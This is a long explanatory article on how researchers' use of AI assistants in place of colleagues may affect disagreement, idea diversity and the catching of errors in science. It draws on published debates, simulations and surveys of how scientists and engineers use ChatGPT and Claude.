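# When researchers consult AI assistants instead of colleagues: effects on disagreement, idea diversity and error correction

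## How research teams find their mistakes

Error correction means finding and repairing mistakes in research, from a mistyped number to an experiment that answers the wrong question, before or after publication. Much of it depends on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) recounts how John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper all saw criticism between people as central to how claims become knowledge. Mill's reason was that any one person's faculties are fallible and any single point of view is partial.

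Researchers can now take questions, half-formed ideas and drafts to an AI assistant when they would once have taken them to a colleague. An AI assistant is a general AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Researchers consult it in conversation or set it to work on a task. A colleague is another human researcher who comments on the work, whether or not they become a coauthor. Whether research teams and their fields then catch more or fewer of their mistakes depends a good deal on who was catching them before.

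### Six chances to catch a mistake

In a hypothetical but ordinary experiment, a psychology team wants to know whether background noise helps students learn. Forty volunteers study a list of words in a soundproof booth, twenty in silence and twenty with a recording of café chatter. A day later, the noise group recalls 15 words on average and the silent group 11. Nobody expected a gap that size, and the team is excited.

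The experiment has three faults. The analysis script should drop the list's easy filler words before scoring, but because of a misnamed file it drops them only for the silent group, which adds two words to the noise group's average. The noise sessions all ran in the morning and the silent ones in the late afternoon, because the team could borrow the loudspeaker only until noon. The team also treats silence as the neutral condition, but a soundproof booth is an odd place to sit and may have unsettled the volunteers. If so, the silence lowered scores and the noise didn't raise them.

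The doctoral student who ran the analysis has the first chance to notice a mistake in it. Unexpected results can alert her. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton recorded two astronomers and a physicist analyzing their own data and found that they kept returning to whatever did not fit their expectations. But she checks the script with the same assumptions she had when she wrote it, and often nobody else checks it. In many labs a single researcher runs the statistics and types the numbers into the paper, as the psychologist Julia Strand writes in the Cognitive Science Society's *Building better cockpits*. If that person forgets to remove filler trials, the mistake gets published.

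Then she mentions the result in the corridor to a postdoc from the lab next door. He borrows the same loudspeaker, always before noon, and during their two-minute conversation he asks when the silent sessions ran. A second person can quickly suggest or dismiss rival explanations. When one of the recorded astronomers suggested that a hidden galaxy might explain an odd pattern of gas, the other said no. The physicist, who was working alone, eventually decided he needed someone else's interpretation.

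Eight or ten people see the slides at the weekly group meeting, including one who helped with the script and another who once sat in the booth and hated it. Trickett and colleagues note that earlier observers of lab meetings found that several people often developed a conclusion together. *Error tight* (Strand, 2023) offers exercises for group meetings in which a lab goes through its own workflow looking for places where mistakes can enter. All of this depends on people speaking up. Project Respect's *Open Science Begins at Home*, an essay from Stanford Medicine, warns that a lab can share all its files and remain opaque if its newest member is afraid to say that something looks odd.

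The team writes the paper and sends the draft to a few colleagues elsewhere, or posts it as a preprint (a public version that has not yet gone through review). The microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2018) recommend this step because formal review involves so few people, and both had improved their own manuscripts after comments on preprints.

The next check is formal peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few experts whether the methods are sound and whether the finding is new and important. These reviewers work mostly from the text. If the authors never thought about the time of day, the paper does not mention it, and a reviewer has little to object to unless they think to ask.

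Last, another lab may replicate the experiment by running it again, usually with slight changes. Suppose that this lab has no booth and puts its silent group in a quiet office. The effect disappears, and somebody then asks for the first time whether the booth caused it. Replication produces new data, which a reviewer reading a manuscript cannot do, but it is expensive. Researchers attempt few replications, and results that later work has contradicted persist in the literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

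### Slips, faults of method and faults of framing

The filler words are a slip, meaning that the student did something other than what she meant to do. Slips include errors in arithmetic, code and citations. People who handle the raw material are usually best placed to notice them, since many slips leave no trace in the finished paper. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, a review of 884 retraction notices (the statements with which journals withdraw articles), includes a case in which someone had entered positive results as negative ones, which no reader of the article could have seen. Other slips are visible in the paper. FORRT's *Error detection* lists averages that are impossible for the stated sample size, and reported probabilities that do not match the test statistics beside them. Casadevall and Fang report that roughly one biomedical article in 25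 contains an image that wrongly appears twice, mostly because of simple errors in assembling the figure.

In a fault of method, the team did what it planned, but the plan cannot support the conclusion. One example is the time of day in the noise experiment, which is a confound, a second difference between the groups that could produce the same result. Other examples are choosing a statistical test that does not suit the data and contamination, which led to the false report that a virus called XMRV causes chronic fatigue syndrome, one of the cases in Science News' *12 reasons research goes wrong*. People who know the technique, such as a statistician or a postdoc who has used the equipment, tend to spot these faults. In the review of retraction notices, 42 percent of notices described problems with generating or acquiring data and 28 percent described problems with preparing or analysing it.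 Both groups mix slips with faults of method, and the notices cover only errors that somebody caught, so the percentages are weak evidence about the errors that remain in print.

The team's belief that silence is neutral is a fault of framing. Other such faults include asking the wrong question and overlooking an explanation. For instance, if the team wanted to advise students on where to revise for an exam, memory for word lists after one day may have been the wrong thing to measure, however carefully they measured it. Some statisticians call the right answer to the wrong problem an error of the third kind, in addition to the two familiar errors of finding an effect that doesn't exist and missing one that does.

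Framing is hard to check because the data and the text can look right even when the framing is wrong. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that data bear on a hypothesis only through background assumptions, and that anyone who keeps asking what supports those assumptions eventually reaches some for which no evidence is available. She concludes that the only check on them is criticism from other members of the community or from other communities. In practice, the critic is often an outsider or a newcomer who has not learned to take the group's assumptions for granted.

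The three kinds overlap. An overlooked confound, for example, is a fault of method but also partly one of framing. There are finer classifications. *Detecting errors that result in retractions* (Andersen and Wray, 2019) sorts the substantial errors behind 35 years of retractions from the journal *Science* and examines how collaborators, editors and referees, and readers could each help to prevent or detect them.

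### Why the early checks matter

If the postdoc had asked about the loudspeaker before the first session, a new timetable would have fixed the problem. After the last session, fixing it requires another forty volunteers. After publication, it requires a correction or a retraction, and other teams may already have designed experiments around the café effect. For this reason, Everyday Scientist's *The Case for Preregistration in Cell Biology*, a guide to writing down an experiment's plan in advance, suggests sending the plan to trusted colleagues for comment before the lab work starts.

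Saving money and time is not the only reason to catch errors early. The Project Respect essay points out that the people most likely to catch an error were in the lab all along, but by the time of submission the figures are polished and everyone on the team is a little attached to the conclusion. This observation comes from experience rather than measurement, though most people who have written a paper will recognise it. Delay does the most harm when the error is in how the team framed its question. If a colleague says in the first week that the question is wrong, the team can change it, but a journal reviewer who says so two years later can do little except recommend rejection.

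Early checks are also informal, so they leave few records. Nobody counts conversations in corridors the way journals count the reviews they commission, so a field could lose a large share of these conversations without the loss appearing in any statistics.

### Where an assistant can stand in

Researchers use AI assistants to generate ideas, critique work in progress and review finished texts. One platform, *TIB AIssistant* (2025), has separate assistants for generating ideas, refining research questions, drafting parts of the paper and reviewing the result. In principle, a researcher could go from the first idea to the final review without anyone else reading the work.

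Researchers can ask an assistant for ideas before they have anything to check, or when a result needs explaining. The neuroscientists in The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI* use language models to brainstorm hypotheses and investigate new results. The student with the noise experiment could ask for ten explanations of the gap, and one might be the booth. Much depends on how she asks, because the question "Why does noise improve memory?" already contains the mistaken assumption that it does.

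An AI assistant can act as critic at the first three points in the sequence. For her own check, the student can give it the script and the data files and ask it to look for errors, and it may well find the misnamed file in seconds. In place of the conversation in the corridor, she can use it as one participant in *ResearchCube* (2026) described using ChatGPT, as a thinking partner that comments on rough ideas but not as something to rely on directly for generating or evaluating them. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 thesis writers and found that nearly three quarters of those who used AI consulted it when they were stuck. For the group meeting, Jones's *What's it like to work with an AI team of virtual scientists* describes systems in which several chatbots mimic the deliberations of a research group.

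Institutions have begun to offer AI feedback on finished papers. In January 2026, Google's Paper Assistant Tool generated comments on about 4,500 papers before their authors submitted them to ICML, a large machine learning conference. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the average wait was about half an hour. Only the papers' authors saw the comments. ICLR, another machine learning conference, has since offered its authors the same tool.

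That service belongs with comments on a draft, whereas formal review decides what gets published. Assistants are now used in formal review too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the artificial intelligence conference AAAI-26 gave every paper in its main track a clearly labelled AI review. Some human reviewers surveyed in *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) give a model the paper and their own review and ask it to challenge the review. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) places the possible uses on a scale from a tool for authors, through a tool for reviewers and a supporting reviewer, to full automation. Google's tool found most of the known errors in a small set of mathematics and computer science papers.

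Replication is the step where an assistant is least able to replace colleagues. It can rerun the analysis on the original data, which would expose the filler words, but it cannot by itself test forty new volunteers in a booth. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Desk* that earlier studies of how scientists use AI covered only desk work, while much of science happens at lab and field sites. Not being in the lab also limits an assistant at earlier steps. The postdoc knew about the loudspeaker because he worked down the hall. An assistant can ask whether the two groups differed in any other way, and a good one probably will, but it learns about the loudspeaker only if the student thinks to mention it or has left a record it can read.

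### Substitution and complementing, teams and fields

Suppose the student's assistant finds the misnamed file. If the student still tells the postdoc about her result, the assistant has complemented her colleague, and the team may catch both the slip and the confound. If she is satisfied with the clean script and tells nobody, the assistant has substituted for her colleague. One ICML author used the tool as a complement and looked forward to comparing its comments with the human ones. Substitution is tempting because feedback from colleagues can be late, harsh or coloured by politics, while an assistant is immediate, patient and nonjudgmental, as an essay in Social Science Space (2026) observes.

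Suppose a colleague finds 40 percent of the errors in a draft, an assistant finds 60 percent, and whether one misses an error does not affect whether the other does. A team that asks only the colleague misses 60 percent of the errors. Replacing the colleague with the assistant cuts that to 40 percent, and asking both cuts it to 24 percent (0.6 × 0.4). This calculation counts all errors equally, though. If the assistant finds mostly slips, while the errors the colleague finds include flaws in framing, the replacement could leave the team worse off.

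Conclusions about one team may not apply to a whole field, meaning all the teams that work on related questions and build on one another's results. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study a mathematical model in which each scientist repeatedly chooses an action, such as an experiment, and sees the outcomes of their own choices and those of their closest colleagues. They prove that a method can be poor for a scientist working alone and still be acceptable, or even necessary, for the members of a community. A method that is sensible for an individual can also fail a community. If every researcher follows the most promising approach, nobody will find out if a less promising one is right.

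Related models by Kevin Zollman suggest that communities whose members hear from only a few others settle on the correct theory more often but more slowly than communities in which everyone hears from everyone. Zollman's example is the peptic ulcer. The theory that acid causes ulcers spread fast, and researchers dropped the bacterial explanation too early. The result is sensitive to the models' assumptions, since later modellers found that the risk of a wrong consensus almost disappears when there are more scientists or the rival theories differ more clearly.

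Research teams that consult the same AI assistant in effect share a colleague. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which is about AI agents that carry out research themselves, warns that agents which look independent may share a model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. The warning also applies to teams that share an assistant. Each team may publish fewer mistakes than before, but the remaining mistakes may be the same across teams. In the noise experiment, a lab without a booth exposed the problem. If that lab had asked the assistant for the standard procedure, it might have rented a booth and missed the problem.

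## Three views of what assistants do to error correction

The lab that rents a booth because an assistant recommended one is an invented example, and people who write about AI in science disagree about how often real teams will make this kind of mistake. Some expect assistants to weaken error correction, some expect them to strengthen it, and others think the effect depends on when researchers consult the assistant, what else they consult, and who is responsible for the result. Most of them write about AI in science generally, so criticism from colleagues is only part of their subject.

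### The case that assistants weaken it

The best-known version of this case comes from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett. Their 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, reviews recent publications on how AI could improve research and identifies four roles that scientists imagine for it. As an Oracle, AI reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. As a Surrogate, it produces data, for instance by answering questionnaires in place of human participants. As a Quant, it analyses datasets that are too large or complex for people. As an Arbiter, it judges manuscripts and predicts which findings will replicate. An assistant that comments on a half-formed idea or a draft is mostly an Oracle or an Arbiter. Surrogates and Quants create demand for these two roles, because they speed up the production of papers that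 somebody then has to read and judge.

Scientists like these roles because they expect more output and less bias. Messeri and Crockett think this appeal leads researchers to trust AI as a member of the team, which exposes them to three illusions about their own understanding. Under the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand something better than they do. Students who answered test questions with AI help, for example, overestimated their own knowledge. The student with the noise experiment might read a fluent account of alertness and memory and feel that she has explained a gap that partly comes from a misnamed file. Under the illusion of exploratory breadth, researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools handle well. Under the illusion of objectivity, they believe an AI tool has no standpoint, or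 represents all standpoints, when it reflects those of its developers and training data.

These illusions matter for error correction because they can hide a loss of variety. Messeri and Crockett call one such loss a monoculture of knowing, in which a few methods and questions crowd out the rest. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common and observations of behaviour rarer, because questionnaires are easier to run on a website. Another loss is a monoculture of knowers, in which one standpoint replaces many. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett compares the danger to that of growing a single crop, which is efficient but lets one disease destroy the whole harvest. An error in an AI model that many fields use can likewise reach all of them. Crockett adds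 that a group with many kinds of minds is more likely to spot a false assumption, such as the noise team's belief that the booth was neutral.

In *Who Do You Trust More*, Hong and Drew (2026), of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, describe how the change might happen inside a lab. They write that early-career scientists have good reason to try out ideas on an assistant, because it feels less risky than asking a superior. But the assistant's confident answers, which probably draw on mainstream ideas, may then replace the arguments between researchers that would have shaped the work. Hong and Drew also expect researchers who delegate their reasoning to become less confident working unaided, which gives them another reason to return to the assistant.

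As a series of premises, the case runs as follows:

1. Researchers find many of their errors through criticism from people whose training, experience and assumptions differ from their own.
2. Such criticism is slow and sometimes unpleasant, while an assistant is immediate and supportive, so researchers will increasingly take their ideas to the assistant instead.
3. Assistants lean towards mainstream ideas and suit some questions better than others, and many researchers use the same few systems.
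4. Researchers overestimate what they understand with an assistant's help, so they do not notice what is missing.
5. Therefore researchers will receive less independent criticism, and errors that it would have exposed will survive and spread.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Messeri and Crockett cite research in which teams with varied ways of thinking solved problems better, especially complex ones. Some of their other evidence is based on citation counts, which are less relevant because a much-cited paper can still be wrong.

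The second premise needs more support, because Hong and Drew's essay offers no data on how often scientists bypass a colleague. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They asked 248 American knowledge workers, all regular AI users, to imagine doing office tasks with or without AI and then rate how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Imagining AI use lowered the average rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, with the largest drop, 0.41 points, for brainstorming. These changes are modest, and they reflect what people said they would do, not choices between real colleagues and a real assistant.

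Researchers have already measured some narrowing, which bears on the third premise. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers that linked AI adoption to a 4.63 percent contraction in the topics scientists study.

Messeri and Crockett do not think that better models will solve the problem, because researchers would trust a more convincing assistant more. Crockett's later essay, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), traces all the risks to scientists handing their judgment to automated systems and the companies that control them. Progress in AI could still weaken the argument, because its third premise concerns how assistants behave. That premise would be less plausible if an assistant regularly proposed unfashionable explanations. Messeri and Crockett see little risk in using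 assistants for routine emails, or for code that the researcher could have written herself.

### The case that assistants strengthen it

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents the positions of four groups of scientists and their replies to one another. The most favourable group, led by the cognitive scientist Eric Schulz, holds that working with a language model is not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. The group accepts that models make mistakes, but points out that people also make errors, plagiarise, fabricate and discriminate. Science already has rules for working with fallible collaborators, such as checking their work and taking responsibility for what one publishes, and the group sees no need for new ones. It used GPT-4 to write the first draft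 of its contribution from meeting notes.

With the practical advantages of assistants added, the argument is:

1. All collaborators are fallible, and science manages this by checking their work rather than by refusing their help.
2. The same checks can deal with an assistant's mistakes.
3. An assistant can criticise work at any hour, and asking it causes no embarrassment.
4. Human critics have little time and miss a good deal.
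5. Therefore researchers with assistants will obtain more criticism, on more of their work, and will correct more errors.

For the third premise, Schulz's group cites a survey of researchers who submitted their own papers to GPT-4 for review. More than half (57.4 percent) found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82.4 percent found it more beneficial than the feedback of at least some human reviewers. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a researcher who had ever had one unhelpful reviewer could agree. Both figures measure researchers' opinions of the comments, and researchers may value a comment that helps them present a mistaken result more clearly. But GPT-4 is several generations old, so the survey probably understates how useful current assistants are.

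Embarrassment changes whom people ask. Vereckey, in *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, describes experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined needing advice about a problem such as credit card debt. Most preferred a human adviser, but not when the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. In another, participants described an embarrassing problem of their own, and 33 percent of those writing to a human tried to justify their behaviour, compared with 15 percent of those writing to an AI. The participants were potential clients of professional advisers, but a student who suspects that she has ruined an analysis with a misnamed file is in a similar position. Zhao, in *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, notes that new employees who ask colleagues for help risk looking incompetent.

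Hong and Drew use the same fact to argue that assistants weaken error correction. The effect depends on whom the student would have asked otherwise. If she would have asked the postdoc, she missed out on what he knew about the loudspeaker by using the assistant. But if she would have been too embarrassed to ask anyone, she lost nothing, and the assistant may have found the file.

As for human critics, the duplicated images in published biomedical articles show that they miss things, but not that assistants notice what people miss.

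In the debate, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West reject the comparison with a collaborator altogether. They describe language models as models of which word forms tend to occur together, with no grasp of their meaning, and doubt that they will outperform specialised tools for most scientific tasks. The contributors were judging the systems of 2023, and this doubt looks much less justified now that Google's Paper Assistant Tool has done well at finding known errors. Their other objections do not depend on how capable the models are. A human collaborator can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it. Writing is part of working out what one thinks, so a researcher who delegates it loses a chance to notice a problem. And if many scientists ask one or a few models for a hypothesis, they may keep getting similar answers where a whole community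 would have produced different ones.

Bender's group also disputes that ordinary checks are enough. When they wrote, no published study had measured how much effort it takes to check a model's output, or how accurately researchers do it under pressure. In a reply included in Binz and colleagues' paper, Schulz's group accepts that checking takes time but argues that models can do more than imitate language, such as combine concepts and criticise their own output.

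A group led by the psychologist Marco Marelli expects assistants to be largely beneficial but also disagrees with Schulz. A supervisor can ask a student for her reasons, correct her, expect her to learn, and decide from experience how far to trust her. Marelli's group argues that researchers cannot understand a model's errors in this way or predict when they will occur, especially at the edges of knowledge, where researchers spend much of their time and the model has probably seen less relevant text.

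Schulz's position has a further difficulty. Corridor conversations and group meetings are among the checks that catch a fallible collaborator's mistakes. If researchers have those conversations with assistants instead, they partly remove a safeguard they are relying on.

### The case that the arrangement decides

The psychologist Matthew Botvinick and the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, the fourth group in the debate, expect AI to eventually do some scientific work better than people, perhaps including inventing hypotheses. They welcome this, but think people should keep choosing the problems and seeking to understand the answers, however capable the systems become. People should choose the problems because judgments of what is worth studying rest on values that change over time; scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disease, for instance. Botvinick and Gershman regard understanding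 as the purpose of basic science, so accurate predictions from a system nobody understands would not be enough. Schulz's group replies that if a system had proved good at choosing topics, scientists should accept its help.

Botvinick and Gershman say who should decide, not who catches more mistakes, but their division of labour would at least keep people thinking about whether the question is the right one. All four groups want human authors to answer for what they publish. Marelli's group adds that researchers should disclose how they used a model, and should settle their quality criteria and verification methods before they use it. It opposes a ban because researchers would probably keep using the models in secret.

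Other researchers have tested whether a change in the tool changes the ideas. Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age*, built a search tool called XYZ, which sorts Google's results into conceptual groups and shows some from each group on the first page. In a competition, 245 people from more than 40 countries proposed ways to reduce household food waste with the help of either XYZ or a standard search. The researchers then grouped the proposals by meaning:

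| Participants | Clusters of ideas with standard search | Clusters of ideas with XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1 | 2 |
| Experts | 2 | 5 |

Judges who did not know which tool each person had used also rated the experts' ideas 11 percent more creative when the experts used XYZ. Lazar and colleagues call the clusters of similar ideas "ideation bubbles". Warwick Business School's *AI bubbles*, an account of the research from Hila Lifshitz's university, describes the narrowing as "a design problem - not a talent problem". It recommends asking an AI for several framings of a problem and for ideas from other industries. However, the experiment compared two search tools, and it remains to be shown whether the same remedy works for chat assistants. A wider range of ideas about food waste also does not necessarily make researchers more likely to notice a confound.

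*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to suggest how an assistant's design could affect a whole field. In the model, a research strategy is a string of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each can depend on others. Scientists improve their strategies by changing one decision at a time, copying a more successful neighbour or asking an AI, which advises only on the computational decisions. When the AI gave everyone the same advice, the community benefited only if those decisions were largely separable from the rest and scientists relied on the AI moderately. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Advice picked at random from several good recommendations helped only under the same conditions. Advice that took account of each scientist's other decisions helped under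 a much wider range of conditions, but Fazelpour and colleagues stress that it depends on good records of details that researchers usually leave unsaid. The simulation shows that uniform advice can do harm, but not how often it does so in real fields.

The argument comes to this:

1. Researchers can consult the same assistant before or after forming their own view, alone or alongside other sources, and privately or in front of colleagues.
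2. These choices affect how varied their ideas are, how independent their judgments are and whether colleagues become involved.
3. Somebody must decide what is worth asking and answer for the result, and at present only people can be accountable in this way.
4. Therefore assistants will improve error correction where people commit themselves first, consult sources that differ and remain responsible, and will damage it where they do not.

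*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* recommends that reviewers record their assessments before they see one another's. The student could likewise write down her own suspicions about the result before she opens the chat. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that using AI does not automatically add new ways of thinking, since most models learn from human writing and absorb its fashions and omissions. It proposes combining systems that differ in training data and design, and treating their disagreements as valuable.

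The study by Chow and colleagues gives this position mixed support. Participants were about 0.31 points more willing, on the five-point scale, to consult a colleague when they had used the AI in a workspace that colleagues could see. Some said the colleague would already know the background and could see that they had tried. But the study found no detectable difference between AI that helped with the task and AI that took it over, or between AI with and without access to the company's documents.

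The claim that everything depends on the arrangement is also hard to refute unless its supporters say in advance which arrangements will help. Good arrangements are also of little use if nobody adopts them, and Chow and colleagues note that in many organisations people still use AI at work mainly through private conversations. If most researchers keep consulting one assistant, alone and before anyone else, people who believe in good arrangements should expect much the same results as Messeri and Crockett do.

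### Six questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is over questions of fact. For example, if researchers still consult colleagues as often as before, individual teams have lost little, and the main remaining danger is that many teams share the same errors. The answers may also differ between slips and mistakes in how a problem is framed.

| Question | If assistants weaken correction | If assistants strengthen it | If the arrangement decides |
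|---|---|---|---|
| Do researchers ask assistants instead of colleagues? | Yes, especially early in their careers and about half-formed ideas | Sometimes, but many of the questions would have gone to nobody | More often when they use assistants in private than when colleagues can see |
| What did colleagues' criticism contribute? | A great deal, above all on framing | Something useful but scarce, slow and uneven | Most when the critics were independent and knew different things |
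| Do assistants disagree with the people who consult them? | Too seldom, because they support the user and repeat mainstream ideas | Often enough to be useful critics | It varies with the question and with whether the user has already revealed a view |
| Do research ideas become more alike? | Yes, across whole fields | Little, because more people can explore more ideas | Yes with one standard tool, less with tools and requests that favour variety |
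| Do errors become shared? | Yes, and researchers mistake agreement for confirmation | Ordinary checks catch most of them | Yes, to the extent that teams rely on the same systems without independent checks |
| How well do assistants find errors? | Better on slips than on faults of framing | Well enough to add substantially to human review | Best when people and assistants judge separately before comparing notes |

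## Whether researchers now ask assistants instead of colleagues

The office workers in Chow and colleagues' study only imagined using AI, whereas Anthropic (2025), the developer of Claude, asked its own staff about their actual use. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about how Claude had changed their work. A common theme in the interviews was that they now went first to Claude with questions that colleagues used to answer.

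### Questions inside an AI company

One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions went to Claude, but also reported asking far more questions than before, so their colleagues may not be getting fewer. An engineer who used to ask her colleagues ten questions a week would still ask them ten if she now asked fifty in total and sent 80 percent to Claude. At 90 percent, she would have to ask a hundred. If her total grew less than that, her colleagues would get fewer questions than before. Some substitution seems likely in this employee's case, but the percentage alone doesn't establish it.

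Another employee's account is less ambiguous. They said Claude had cut their dependence on the team by 80 percent, but the remaining 20 percent was crucial, and for that they still talked to people. About half reported that collaboration in their team had not changed. Others said they worked with Claude more than with any colleague. One was glad not to take up other people's time, while another disliked how often colleagues answered a question with "have you asked Claude?" Claude also seemed to complement work with colleagues. One engineer described how a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could shrink to a working session of a couple of hours, with colleagues in the room to give feedback.

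Anthropic describes the overall effect as a filter, in which Claude handles routine questions and colleagues get those that need context or strategy. A team loses little if its members sort their questions correctly, but to do that, they have to know which kind of question they have. The student with the noise experiment might well have thought hers was routine, and she would not have thought to ask the postdoc about the timing of the sessions.

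Several employees said that mentoring had changed. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but added that they now got better answers and learned faster. Senior staff may now know less about what junior staff are doing, because they learn about the work partly from the questions they are asked. For example, a senior engineer who is asked how to merge two tables can also ask why the tables need to be merged.

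Some employees also worried about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude, since checking code takes the same skills that people may lose when they stop writing it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, and said that only someone with experience would have recognised the danger. Some employees now do certain tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Others think that the skills they are losing don't matter much, or that they could recover them. The study recorded these worries but did not test anyone's skills. If the worries are justified, the harm will appear late, because today's experts can still judge a colleague's work even as fewer juniors learn how.

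The study has several limitations. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents work for the company that sells Claude. About half responded to posts in internal chat channels and the rest to direct messages, which 31 percent of recipients answered. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so employees with strong feelings about Claude are probably overrepresented. Much of the work was programming, where people can often test an answer by running the code. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old, and better models have probably raised the share of questions that go to Claude.

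In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the programming tool Claude Code, describes a similar shift on her team. An engineer with a question about a piece of code used to look for the person who wrote it. The norm now is to ask Claude first, and then to consider whether the team could automate answering the question. One reason is that Claude assists with every change to the code, so knowing who made a change is less useful than it used to be.

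This suggests that substitution can reinforce itself, because an engineer who lets Claude write her code may know less about it, which gives her colleagues less reason to ask her. Fung still wants people to judge legal risk, security-sensitive code and what makes a good product, while Claude checks style, catches bugs and adds tests. Her account appeared on a company blog that promotes the product, and it describes the team's policy, not how often anyone follows it.

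The same month, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*, reported that Fung had said on a podcast that work on the team had begun to feel lonely because everyone spent so much time with their AI agents. The company responded with hackathons and with lunches at which employees program in pairs, and Fung considered both a success. The lunches restore contact between colleagues, but perhaps not much criticism. According to a company spokesperson, programming in pairs used to mean working through a hard problem together, and now increasingly means seeing how a colleague uses the tools. Two people comparing how they use Claude may still notice a mistake in the work, though that is not the purpose of their meeting.

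### What scientists bring to ChatGPT

Engineers at an AI company are unusual, and academic scientists may behave differently. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including biology, physics and mathematics. Software sorted the messages by task and the research team did not read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but meant that no one checked the sorting.

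Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but many scientists also used ChatGPT for conversations they might once have had with colleagues. The summary page for OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68 percent used it to develop research ideas. The threshold for being counted was low. According to *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a summary of the research by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the figure includes anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study. In about 36 percent of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had. In about 35 percent they asked for help with a specific question they supplied, and in about 23 percent they asked ChatGPT to propose the question.

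Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT what to investigate, whereas those developing a particular question usually bring their own and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. In the second case, ChatGPT has the same role as the postdoc in the noise experiment.

More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that relays coverage by the journal *Nature*. The report presents this as a finding about peer review and quotes the research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, who finds it somewhat worrying because many journals restrict or forbid the practice. If these evaluations were peer reviews, an author can send a paper to human reviewers and unknowingly receive comments that came partly from an assistant.

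Scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT by asking it to clarify, check or revise its output. The rate was 38 percent for writing and communication, and 34 percent for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. They may have checked the output from the other two thirds in ways the messages don't show, such as running the code, looking up the reference or showing the answer to a colleague. In an accompanying survey of 251 participants, the most common difficulty was the time spent checking and correcting output, which 45.4 percent named.

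The scientists had chosen to join a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the programme drew more than 13,000 applications in its first wave and that the company would pick the first cohort by lottery from the eligible applicants. Even if the lottery winners are representative of the applicants, the applicants were people who wanted more ChatGPT, so the 68 percent is probably too high for scientists in general. The study's three authors also all work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor.

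A Google survey suggests that use is common outside this programme too. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of more than 600 scientists used some form of AI every day, although this includes specialised scientific models as well as chat assistants. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week and spending most of it on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output.

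That backlog matters even if researchers talk to their colleagues as much as before. Suppose a research group spends two hours a week discussing new ideas. If it used to have four ideas to discuss and now has twelve, each idea gets ten minutes instead of thirty, which leaves less time to criticize it.

Both studies show that scientists consult assistants often, and the messages to ChatGPT show that they do so partly for help that colleagues used to provide. Neither result shows whether the scientists also asked a colleague, or would have asked one if they had no assistant.

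### The return of the single author

Publication records cover far more researchers than any survey and go back decades, though they record coauthorship rather than conversations. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) examined over 300 million works from 1990 to 2025, about 126 million of them classed as peer-reviewed papers. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades as research became more specialised. If assistants now do work that coauthors used to do, such as writing, coding and statistics, that decline should slow or reverse.

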